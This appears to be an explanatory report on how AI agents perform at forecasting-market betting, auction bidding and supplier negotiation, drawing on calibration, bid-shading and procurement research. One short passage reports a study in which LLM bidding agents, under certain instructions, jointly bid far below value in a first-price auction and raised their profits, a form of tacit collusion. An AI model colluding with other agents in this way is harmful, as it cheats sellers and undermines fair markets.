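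Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because it feels safer. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, gave this habit a better justification. They showed that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a revised belief:

revised belief = λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × market price

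An agent that bets half Kelly is therefore giving equal weight to its own 60% and the market's 50%, and betting as if the probability were 55%. In theory, an agent trading against fully rational opponents should set λ to zero, because the price already reflects at least as much information as the agent has. Real traders are not fully rational, but their combined opinion is hard to beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports contest in which the simple average of all predictions did better than 99.7% of participants.

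### What models know about their own abilities

An agent that knew how often it was right could choose its stakes accordingly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested whether models know this by giving five of them 300 Kalshi questions that were settled after their training data ended. The models saw each question and its rules, then gave an answer and a probability. They chose the right answer 64–69% of the time. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong in 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32% (Qwen3-235B) of cases, while well-calibrated models would have been wrong in fewer than 10%.

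Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall calibration, but only 14 of the 20 events to which it gave a probability above 90% happened. Its forecasts for these events averaged about 95%. If a contract on such an event cost 85 cents, an agent using that average forecast and the Kelly rule would have staked two-thirds of its wealth on something worth about 70 cents. Twenty forecasts are too few for a precise figure, but each loss at that stake would cut the agent's wealth by two-thirds.

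Nel also reports that the other four models did worse than a forecaster who answered 40% to every question. This result is doubtful, at least for GPT-5.2. The models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, even though its other scores imply that it answered "no" to most questions. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, which would make its calibration look much worse than it was.

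Models also misjudge whether they can do tasks they are about to attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of success. Accepting or refusing every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered.

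All the models overestimated their chances of success. Given those estimates, their decisions to accept or refuse contracts were approximately rational, so better decision rules would not have helped them much. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time. Its profits rose mainly because it took fewer risks, as it barely improved at telling which tasks it could do.

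In a separate experiment with longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent's confidence after an hour of research may therefore be less reliable than its confidence at the start. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models, and newer or larger models were not consistently better, although Claude models improved on the simpler tasks.

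People are also overconfident, but apparently less so than language models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Human participants were about as accurate as the better models but much less overconfident. This difference in overconfidence was largest on questions where the models were less confident.

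Markets give slower and noisier feedback than coding tasks. A program that fails its tests is wrong, but a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the trade was a good one. Zhang (2026) found that language models repeatedly timed their trades badly within the day, with worse returns while they held a share than while they stayed out of it. Giving the models their own earlier notes made them stick more closely to their habits. On days when they held a share for only part of the day, the notes were associated with even worse timing.

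In the first season of Alpha Arena, the models' stated confidence did not correlate with their results, according to BestHub's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?*. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says all the models except Qwen3-Max used their highest reasoning setting, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain this. But two weeks of trading by six models could easily be too little data to show a weak relationship.

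Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better calibrated. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) still described trading agents' stated confidence as miscalibrated. The survey ranks an agent's own account of its reasoning and confidence as the weakest kind of evidence about the agent, below activity logs, repeated tests and brokers' records.

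### Why good forecasts may not earn money

Models forecast better when they can see news and market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models both and asked them to forecast 1,367 events on Kalshi, most of them in sport. It scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market price 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was better calibrated than the market.

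GPT-5's forecasts would still have lost money. Yang and colleagues calculated the return from staking $1 on every contract, choosing "yes" or "no" according to which looked like better value. GPT-5 got back an average of 94.3 cents, the most of the five models they highlighted. Using the market's own probabilities returned 89.9 cents. GPT-5's forecasts may therefore have added about 4 cents per dollar, but a bettor needed them to add about 10 cents to break even.

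The test was harsh because it required a bet on every contract, whereas a real agent could skip those where it saw little or no advantage. Several models also beat the market's forecasts when the event was still far away, while the market did better in the final hours, so an agent might improve its results by betting early. These results show that matching the market's accuracy isn't enough to make money, but they don't show that GPT-5 could never make any.

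Beygelzimer and colleagues show why mathematically. If an agent gives an event probability p and the market gives it q, a Kelly bet multiplies the agent's wealth by p ÷ q if the event happens and by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) if it doesn't. The agent's wealth therefore grows over time only if the probabilities it gives to the outcomes that occur have a higher average logarithm than the market's.

An agent that is only as accurate as the price can still have an edge if its errors differ from the price's. Suppose the price implies 50%, the agent estimates 54%, and their errors are independent and equally large. The best estimate is then the average of the two, 52%. But if the buying price is 4 cents above the selling price, the agent has to pay 52 cents, which leaves it no edge. The models in Yang and colleagues' test had seen the market price, so their errors were probably not independent of the market's.

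Accuracy can also be the wrong target. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small Qwen model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, its predictions were more accurate, but it earned less in simulated trading than the untrained model. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

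Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which weighted every day equally. A trader who gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses about 1.7% overall. The experiment covered one very small model and one asset, so it doesn't rule out that a reward based on profit and risk would work better. But that reward would be much noisier, because one large price move could outweigh many good decisions.

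Market prices do sometimes have predictable errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and fitted this formula to different types of event:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

P is the corrected probability and q is the price. If a is zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the result, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the final two days.

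An agent could use the formula to trade without making its own forecast of an election. But Le estimates that about half the variation in b between groups of trades is noise, and the pattern may weaken as other traders learn about it. The agent would also need to check the intercept a, which the 83% figure leaves out.

### Can an agent correct its overconfidence?

Developers may be able to fix agents' overconfidence. Some models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment corrected part of it after seeing only a few failures. Ren and colleagues conclude from their survey that researchers can measure miscalibration and partly correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues point to BLF, a forecasting system that combines several attempts at each question and then adjusts the probabilities. BLF achieved substantially better Brier scores and led ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, though the adjustment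 was only one of several changes.

Developers can also correct a model's forecasts without changing the model, by fitting Le's formula to its past forecasts on settled questions instead of to market prices. Suppose events to which a model gives a 95% chance happen only 70% of the time, and a is zero. Then b is about 0.29, and the developer should read a stated 80% as about 60%.

Good calibration can stop an agent from making bad bets, but it doesn't give the agent an edge. If 40% of questions resolve to "yes", a forecaster who always answers 40% is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular question. If an agent has no useful information, correcting its forecasts shrinks its supposed edge until it stops trading. This still helps the user, whose money stays in the default policy.

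Calibration across all forecasts also isn't enough, because an agent bets only where it disagrees most with the price, and that is where it is most likely to have missed something other traders know. In a replay of one agent's Polymarket forecasts by Wang, Wang and colleagues, staking more on larger estimated edges increased the loss from 10.7% to 55.5%. A developer should therefore check how often an agent is right at a given combination of forecast and price, which takes far more data than checking the forecasts alone.

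Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest adjusting how much an agent trusts its own forecasts based on its results. The agent starts by giving some weight to its own forecasts and the rest to the market price, then shifts weight towards whichever has predicted better. If it starts with half the weight on its own forecasts, it can lose at most half of its wealth before trading costs, however bad those forecasts are. Starting with 5% would limit the loss on a $10,000 account to $500 before trading costs, but an agent with a real edge would then take longer to profit from it.

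## When is a simple bidding rule best in an auction?

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. An agent that knows what the item is worth to its user should bid exactly that amount, and judgment about rivals can't improve on it. An agent that overrates its own judgment does the least harm in cases like this. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the agent must bid below the item's value, and how far below depends on its rivals. If nobody knows what the item is worth, the agent has to consider what rivals know even in a second-price auction.

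### The second-price auction

Bidding $100 for the $100 camera was the best choice against rival bids of $80 and $110. The same reasoning works for any item worth v to the user and any highest rival bid m:

1. If m is below v, a bid of v wins and gains v − m. Every other bid above m gains the same amount, because m sets the price. A bid below m loses the item and gains nothing.
2. If m is above v, a bid of v loses the auction and costs nothing. Every other bid below m has the same result. A bid above m wins the item at a loss of m − v.
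3. If m equals v, the agent gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

No other bid does better than v in any of these cases. William Vickrey published this result in 1961. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) points out that the result doesn't depend on any assumption about how much rivals value the item. The argument also doesn't use probabilities, so a better forecast of m can't improve the bid.

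The rule has conditions. The price must depend only on rivals' bids, so the rule fails if the seller can raise the minimum price after seeing the agent's bid. In a series of auctions, a bid must not change prices in later auctions. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) has to assume this in its proof for repeated auctions. The agent must also account for the user's alternatives. If a camera is worth $100 to a user who wants only one, and the agent expects to gain $15 by waiting for the next auction, it should bid no more than $85 today.

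### The first-price auction

A bidder who wins a first-price auction by bidding v, its full value for the item, gains nothing. Bidding less increases the gain from winning but makes winning less likely.

The standard model has n bidders, each of whom knows only their own value. The values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Suppose every rival bids the same share k of their value. The agent's best bid, b, then follows in four steps:

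1. A rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100k, so b beats one rival with probability b ÷ 100k.
2. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b ÷ 100k)^(n−1).
3. The expected gain is (v − b) × (b ÷ 100k)^(n−1).
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1) × (v − b) = b, so b = (n − 1)/n × v.

If everyone bids this way, nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, so the bids are an equilibrium. A bidder with a value of $60 should bid $30 against one rival, $40 against two and $54 against nine.

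Since k drops out, the agent doesn't need to know how far below their values its rivals bid, as long as they all bid the same fraction of their values and its own bid stays below 100 × k. It does need to know how many rivals there are and how their values are distributed. Suppose the agent expects two rivals and bids $40, but only one turns up and bids half their value. The agent's expected gain is then 80% × $20 = $16, but with a bid of $30 it would have been 60% × $30 = $18.

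In this model, the first-price rule doesn't make the item more expensive on average. A bidder who values the item at $60 and beats two rivals in a second-price auction also pays $40 on average. The second-highest bid sets the discount in that auction, while a first-price bidder has to estimate it.

### The winner's curse

An oil field or a pallet of returned goods is worth about the same to every buyer, but nobody knows exactly how much. Each bidder estimates the value, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. That estimate is usually too high, as in the optimizer's curse, except that the selection is among bidders rather than one agent's options.

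Suppose five bidders' errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −$10 and +$10. On average, the five errors divide this $20 range into six equal gaps of $3.33. The largest error is one gap below the top, so the highest estimate is too high by an average of $6.67. For n bidders with errors of up to ε, the same reasoning gives:

expected error of the highest estimate = ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

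An agent that estimates the item at $100 and had no strong idea of its value beforehand should therefore value it at about $93.30 if it expects to win only when its estimate is the highest. Bidding that much in a first-price auction would only break even on average. In equilibrium, each bidder bids the full $10 below their estimate, and the winner gains an average of $3.33.

The correction grows with the number of bidders, from $3.33 with two to $8.18 with ten. A bidder who knows their own value should bid more when there are more rivals, but one who is estimating a common value also has more reason to be cautious.

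Second-price rules don't remove the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an auction that Avery and Kagel tested in 1997, in which two bidders each see one number between 1 and 4 and the item is worth the sum. A bidder who sees 1.5 expects the other number to be 2.5 and so estimates the value at $4. The equilibrium bid is twice one's own number, or $3. Suppose the rival sees 1.8 and follows this rule, bidding $3.60. If the first bidder had bid $4, they would win and pay $3.60 for an item worth $3.30. Bidding one's estimate is no longer safe, because a rival's bid also carries information about the value.

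People often fail to make the correction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that winners in laboratory auctions run by Kagel and Levin in 1986 lost an average of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. Bidders who corrected fully would not have expected to lose money in either case.

### Software that bids for advertisers

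Advertisers once entered detailed bids themselves, such as one for each group of search keywords. As Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe, many now leave this to automated bidding systems, of which Google's Smart Bidding is one. Advertisers can choose between policies that leave different amounts to the software:

- **Fixed bid:** The advertiser offers, say, $1 for every click on a keyword. This needs no forecast, but it pays the same for likely and unlikely buyers.
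- **Fixed return target:** The advertiser asks for, say, $4 of sales per $1 of advertising. The software predicts the sales from each click and bids more for the better ones.
- **Adaptive pacing:** The advertiser sets a daily budget. The software lowers all its bids when it is spending too fast and raises them when it is spending too slowly.

Pacing a limited budget takes little judgment in second-price auctions. The advertiser should buy the clicks that offer the most value per dollar. Suppose it can afford every click that costs up to 70% of the click's value. If its software bids 70% of each click's value, it wins exactly those clicks, whatever rivals do. The software has to adjust only that percentage, which it can do by watching its own spending. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng and Mao, 2021) cites a proof that this "uniform bidding" is optimal for automated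 bidders when the underlying auction rewards truthful bids.

The advertiser still has to choose the right goal. Suppose a shop makes 25 cents of profit, before advertising, on each dollar of sales. With a target of $4 of sales per $1 of advertising, software that maximises sales will keep buying clicks until the average return falls to that level. The shop will then spend all of its profit on advertising. A higher target would bring in fewer sales but leave the shop some profit.

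First-price auctions make pacing harder because the right discount depends on the competition for each ad. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) finds that using the same percentage for every ad can work poorly in these auctions, and that varying it can do much better.

### What happened when exchanges changed their rules

Ad exchanges auction space on a web page in milliseconds, while the page loads. Most used second-price rules until 2018. Google switched to first-price rules in 2019, and by 2020 most auctions for display ads (the banners and boxes on web pages) had switched too, according to *Double Distributionally Robust Bid Shading for First Price Auctions* (2024).

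*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) explains part of the reason for the switch to first-price auctions. Websites noticed that the highest bid was often far above the second-highest and began using software to raise their minimum prices. Some advertisers suspected that sellers were setting these minimums after seeing the bids, which would have made truthful bidding expensive. First-price rules removed that suspicion, but advertisers could no longer follow the simple rule of bidding what an ad was worth to them.

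Goke and colleagues used data from the exchange Xandr to compare websites that had switched from second-price to first-price auctions with websites that hadn't yet. The average price of an ad rose by 25–70% after the switch. In the uniform-value model, if bidders had kept bidding their full values, the price would have risen by 50% with three bidders and 25% with five, so many bidders probably shaded their bids too little at first. After the later switches, the increase tended to fade within 30 to 60 days, as one would expect if bidders were learning. The evidence for this is mixed, because the size and persistence of the increase depended on the statistical method.

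Some bidders adapted better than others. In three of the four switches that Goke and colleagues studied, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software than for the others. They also cite Alcobendas and Zeithammer, who found that bidders on another platform still shaded their bids too little for about half of the ads three months after the switch.

Shading software usually estimates the chance of winning at each possible bid, then picks the bid with the highest expected gain. Suppose an ad is worth $10 to the advertiser. If a $5 bid wins 45% of the time, a $6 bid 60% and a $7 bid 65%, the expected gains are $2.25, $2.40 and $1.95, so the software should bid $6.

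*Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) estimates that advertisers would pay about twice as much per ad without shading (bidding below full value). Its method earned about 7% more surplus (value minus price) than simpler methods that bid the likely winning price. Bidding full value in a first-price auction earns no surplus, so the simpler methods already achieved about 93% of the better method's gain over bidding full value. The remaining 7% can still be worth millions of dollars to a large advertising platform.

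Small advertisers don't need to build their own bid-shading software. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) lists default shading services from Google, Rubicon and AppNexus (Xandr's earlier name). An advertiser that uses one of these services has to trust a company that also runs the auction for the seller.

Companies that shade their own bids often have poor data. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) explains that some exchanges tell every bidder the lowest bid that would have won, while others tell them only whether they won or lost. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2025), by Huang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, describes another problem. The expected gain can rise, fall and rise again as the bid increases, so a quick search may settle on the wrong peak. Their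 system generates several possible bids and compares them, and Meituan uses it for billions of bid requests a day.

*Double Distributionally Robust Bid Shading for First Price Auctions* describes a more cautious method, in which the bidder allows that its estimates of value and of the chance of winning could both be wrong. It then chooses the bid with the best result in the worst plausible case. A trading agent that shrinks its estimated edge towards zero guards against the same kind of error.

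### Do language models recognise the simple rule?

Older models often failed to bid their exact value in second-price auctions, where doing so is the best rule. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models bid in such auctions with three bidders and values of up to $49. They told each model its value, so it only had to repeat that number. On average, GPT-4o bid $3.30 too little, Gemma 3 27B $5.30, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60 and Claude 3.5 Haiku $0.50. People in such experiments usually bid too much.

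The models seemed to reason as if they were in a first-price auction. A typical plan was to bid a little below the value "to keep a profit margin". GPT-4o used much the same rule in both kinds of auction, bidding an average of 82% of its value in first-price auctions, where the equilibrium was 67%, and 88% in second-price auctions, where it should have bid 100%.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table shows the average distance between the bid and the true value across all four models.

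| Added to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| A question about what the other players will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Asking the models to think about their rivals made their bids worse, as one might expect in an auction where those thoughts are irrelevant. The models did better in an ascending auction, where the price rises step by step and each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in.

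Newer models mostly follow the rule of bidding their true value. Under the standard wording, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by an average of only 3 cents, and many of the models' plans included a formal argument for bidding truthfully.

But two of the models did worse with one rewording, in which Zhu and colleagues called the highest rival bid the "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose to $2.24. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction, but it was bidding in a different type of auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

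Small errors cost little in a second-price auction. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder and two rivals bid truthfully. Bidding $3.30 too little reduces the bidder's expected gain by about 3%, because the error matters only when the highest rival bid is between $26.70 and $30. Bidding $20, the two-thirds of value that the first-price formula gives for three bidders, reduces it by 26%.

In first-price auctions, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the equilibrium bid by 24–28%, mostly by bidding too much. People missed it by about 25%. GPT-5-mini was almost exactly right, but the researchers had told it how many rivals there were and how their values were distributed. An agent in a real market would have to estimate both.

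Instructions can also change how hard agents compete. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a two-bidder first-price auction in which agents given one set of opening instructions bid close to full value and earned profits equal to 0.6% of that value. With different instructions, they bid much less and earned 11.5%. The lower bids were profitable because both agents made them, and an agent that bid so little against a rival bidding close to full value would usually have lost.

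Common-value auctions were harder, even for GPT-5-mini. It deviated from the theoretical benchmark by 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, compared with less than 1.4% when it was told its own value. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the common-value measure was based on profits, and GPT-5-mini made only 30 bids under each rule. The researchers told the agents that their own estimates could be off by up to $20, but also that the item was worth between $20 and $29, so an agent could have avoided losses with the simple rule of never bidding above $20.

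Shah and colleagues also varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions with GPT-4o. Under first-price rules, winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, where no winner made a profit. Under second-price rules, they gained an average of $1.30 with four bidders but lost $2.83 with seven. Like people, the model did not adjust its bids enough for the number of competitors.

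Models can also lose money when they are given the forecasts. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six small reasoning models by giving them an item's value and a list of possible bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. As in the $10 ad example, the models only had to do the multiplication and pick the best bid. When the researchers cut off their reasoning at 768 tokens (pieces of words), the models earned 7–17% less surplus than a simple calculator. Many models wrote down numbers that showed which bid was best, then chose another, often the highest on the list.

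With up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, five of the models closed 91–100% of the gap between a model that did no reasoning and the calculator. For four of them, this cost about half a cent to one cent per decision. That is cheap for a bid with an expected profit of $1.75, the smallest expected profit in the test, but too expensive for a single ad view that sells for a fraction of a cent.

Developers can leave the exact bid to ordinary software. Li (2026), in *LBM*, warns that language models can hallucinate and make poor decisions when they bid for ads directly, and proposes using one model to reason about strategy and another to set the bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bid for tasks. Under second-price rules, the market's software sets each bid equal to the agent's estimated value, so agents can't bid strategically. The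 software trains agents to shade their bids only under first-price rules.

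## When should a purchasing agent negotiate rather than follow a fixed procedure?

For a standard product that several suppliers sell, a purchasing agent should usually run a tender, because an extra bidder benefits the buyer more than skilful bargaining does. Negotiation is more useful when there are few suppliers or when the buyer doesn't yet know exactly what to order. It can also be worthwhile for contracts so small that nobody would otherwise bargain over them. When both sides use AI agents, the user of the weaker agent tends to get worse prices and probably won't notice.

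### Three simple procedures

One default is a tender, in which the cheapest qualifying offer wins, as in the purchase of 200 office chairs. Another is a price ceiling, which the buyer sets before talking to any seller. If one shop lists a toner cartridge at $40, the agent has no reason to pay another shop more than $40 plus whatever faster delivery is worth to the user. A third is to collect all the posted offers, add delivery and taxes, and buy the cheapest one that meets the user's needs.

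Haggling requires the agent to guess the lowest price a seller would accept, and the seller gains if that guess is too high. None of these procedures requires such a guess.

### Why one more bidder beats bargaining skill

In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) asked how much bargaining power is worth to someone selling a company. In their simplest example, the seller has no use for the item and faces one buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best strategy is to name a price of 1/2 and refuse to lower it. The buyer accepts half the time, so the seller earns 1/4 on average.

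Now suppose a second such buyer arrives, and the seller lets the two bid against each other with no minimum price. The bidding stops when the buyer with the lower value drops out. The average price is 1/3, so the seller earns more than before, despite having given up all bargaining power.

The proof borrows the idea of marginal revenue, the extra income from selling slightly more:

1. At a price of v, a buyer accepts with probability q = 1 − v, so expected revenue is q × (1 − q). Its derivative, 1 − 2q, is the marginal revenue of a buyer whose value is v. It equals 2v − 1.
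2. A seller's expected revenue equals the average marginal revenue of whoever gets the item, counting zero if nobody does.
3. With one buyer, the best price leads to a sale only when marginal revenue is positive. The seller therefore earns the average of max(MR₁, 0).
4. With two buyers, the one with the higher value wins and also has the higher marginal revenue. The seller earns the average of max(MR₁, MR₂).
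5. MR₂ averages zero, because selling to everyone at a price of zero brings in nothing. Replacing the fixed zero in step 3 with a number that varies around zero can only raise the average of the maximum.

By the same reasoning, an auction with N + 1 bidders beats the best possible negotiation with N bidders. The full result assumes that bidders don't care about risk and don't differ systematically from one another, that their private information is independent, and that marginal revenue rises with a bidder's value.

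The theorem also requires every bidder to be "serious", meaning willing to pay at least what the item is worth to the seller. If the second buyer is serious only with probability p, the auction earns p × 1/3, which is more than 1/4 only if p is above 75%. An agent that adds suppliers who probably can't deliver to its tender gains much less than the theorem suggests.

Bulow and Klemperer note that the result also applies to buyers. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the user, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $60 and $100. Suppliers underbid one another until only one is left. The table shows the user's average gain when the agent will pay up to $100 and when it will pay at most $80, the best ceiling in this example.

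| Suppliers | Gain with a $100 limit | Gain with an $80 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $13.33 | $16.67 |
| 3 | $20.00 | $21.25 |
| 4 | $24.00 | $24.50 |

With two suppliers, a tough ceiling of $80 adds $3.33 to the user's average gain, while a third supplier adds $6.67. With four suppliers, the ceiling adds only 50 cents. Setting the ceiling also requires a forecast of suppliers' costs. If those costs turn out to run from $80 to $100, an agent that insists on $80 will almost never buy anything. The $100 limit needs no forecast because it is what the item is worth to the user.

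*A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* reports a laboratory experiment that compared sealed-bid auctions with a procedure in which the buyer collects offers and then uses them to press the sellers for lower prices. Prices were about the same under both methods when there were four sellers, but with two sellers, the buyers who negotiated paid more.

Extra bidders aren't always free, though. If five suppliers each spend $500 preparing an offer, together they spend $2,500 to win one contract, and over time they have to recover that money through higher prices. In a later paper, Bulow and Klemperer argue that auctions are inefficient when entry is costly. Approaching bidders one at a time wastes less, because later bidders can see the early bids before deciding whether to spend money on an offer. A seller who can capture enough of that saving does better this way than with an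 auction, and the same should hold for a buyer.

The original theorem also applies to offers that expire, such as a supplier's offer of 5% off if the agent signs today without asking anyone else. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent should decline and ask for other bids. Bulow and Klemperer give the example of the film company Paramount, which agreed in 1993 to sell itself to Viacom on terms that penalised any rival buyer, including a $100 million break-up fee. Paramount argued that it had obtained a higher price by excluding other bidders. QVC, a rival bidder, sued and won in the Delaware courts.

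### When the plans will change

A tender compares prices for a fixed specification, so it works less well when the specification is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a user wants to renovate a kitchen, and the plans overlook a drain behind a wall. Builder A notices the drain, bids $95,000 for the plans as drawn, and charges $15,000 to move the drain once work has begun and switching builders is difficult. Builder B bids $100,000 and, if asked for advice, would have pointed out the drain and moved it for $6,000. Builder A wins the tender and the user pays $110,000, but would have paid $106,000 if the agent had consulted Builder B and hired them.

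*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines why buyers auctioned some private-sector building contracts and negotiated others in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. The study suggests that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, the contract is incomplete and few bidders are available. An auction may also keep the buyer from using the builder's expertise while designing the project. Because buyers chose the method themselves, these contracts are better evidence of what experienced buyers prefer than of how much either method saves.

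Changes after signing can matter more than the bidding. In a study of highway contracts, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the costs of adapting contracts were much larger than the distortions from bidders' private information and local market power, which a well-designed auction is supposed to reduce. The lowest bidder may also be the one who most underestimated the cost of the job, a problem known as the winner's curse.

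If a purchasing agent asks every supplier what is wrong with its plans, corrects them and then runs an auction, suppliers have less reason to look for improvements because they expect rivals to bid on their ideas. In a theoretical model, Herweg and Schmidt's *Auctions vs Negotiations* shows that negotiation gives sellers a stronger incentive to look for improvements. In that model, negotiation always beats an auction if sellers are likely to know of improvements the buyer has missed, later changes are expensive and the buyer has a strong enough bargaining position. An agent that bargains badly may not meet the last condition.

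### Small contracts that nobody negotiates

Large companies often don't negotiate with their smallest suppliers. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that about 20% of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Hiring more people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. For example, if bargaining saves 1.5% on a $20,000 contract, the company gains $300, but two days of a buyer's time at $400 a day cost $800. Software that costs a few dollars per negotiation can make the same contract worth bargaining over.

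Walmart tried negotiating with suppliers through a chatbot from the company Pactum. According to pilot results quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference for purchasing managers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 of the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 more days to pay. *Negotiating with a robot*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, gives a larger saving of 3% on goods such as office supplies and shopping carts. By 2026 the software was negotiating with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

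These savings don't show that the chatbot bargained well, because some suppliers might have conceded as much in reply to a form letter. The longer payment terms may also cost suppliers more than they save Walmart. If Walmart can borrow at 5% a year, paying 35 days later is worth about 0.5% of the invoice. A small supplier that borrows at 12% loses about 1.2%, and it may try to recover the money in the next contract.

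Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, ran three experiments in which a buyer chatbot based on ChatGPT negotiated with people playing suppliers. Two used business students and one used professional negotiators. When the researchers told the chatbot to compete instead of collaborate, it won larger discounts and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. But suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. They also began to use more insistent and intimidating language themselves. A competitive style may therefore suit a single purchase better than a long relationship, though the experiments didn't follow suppliers through later contracts.

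Companies also have trouble putting such software to work. CAPS Research's *CAPS News* (2026), which draws on pilots at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, reports that many pilots stall because of scattered data, weak oversight and lack of preparation. Other companies, such as a health company described in MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, use AI only to advise human negotiators.

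### Agents that stop at the first offer

An agent can't benefit from competition if it buys before competing offers arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for Mexican meals or building contractors, and each business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and a purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The customer's agent could search, question businesses, receive proposals and pay.

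Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing proposals when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some tests.

Always taking the first offer costs nothing when offers are equal but is expensive when they differ. If three prices are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $120, the first averages $100 and the lowest averages $90. Sellers that noticed the habit would also have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices. Ordinary software could prevent the mistake by running a small tender, in which it waits for three offers or a deadline and then sorts the offers by total price.

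Customers gained less when the agents saw longer lists of businesses. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't choose better. In Bulow and Klemperer's model another serious bidder always helps, but here the extra businesses were often poor matches, and the agents had trouble sorting them.

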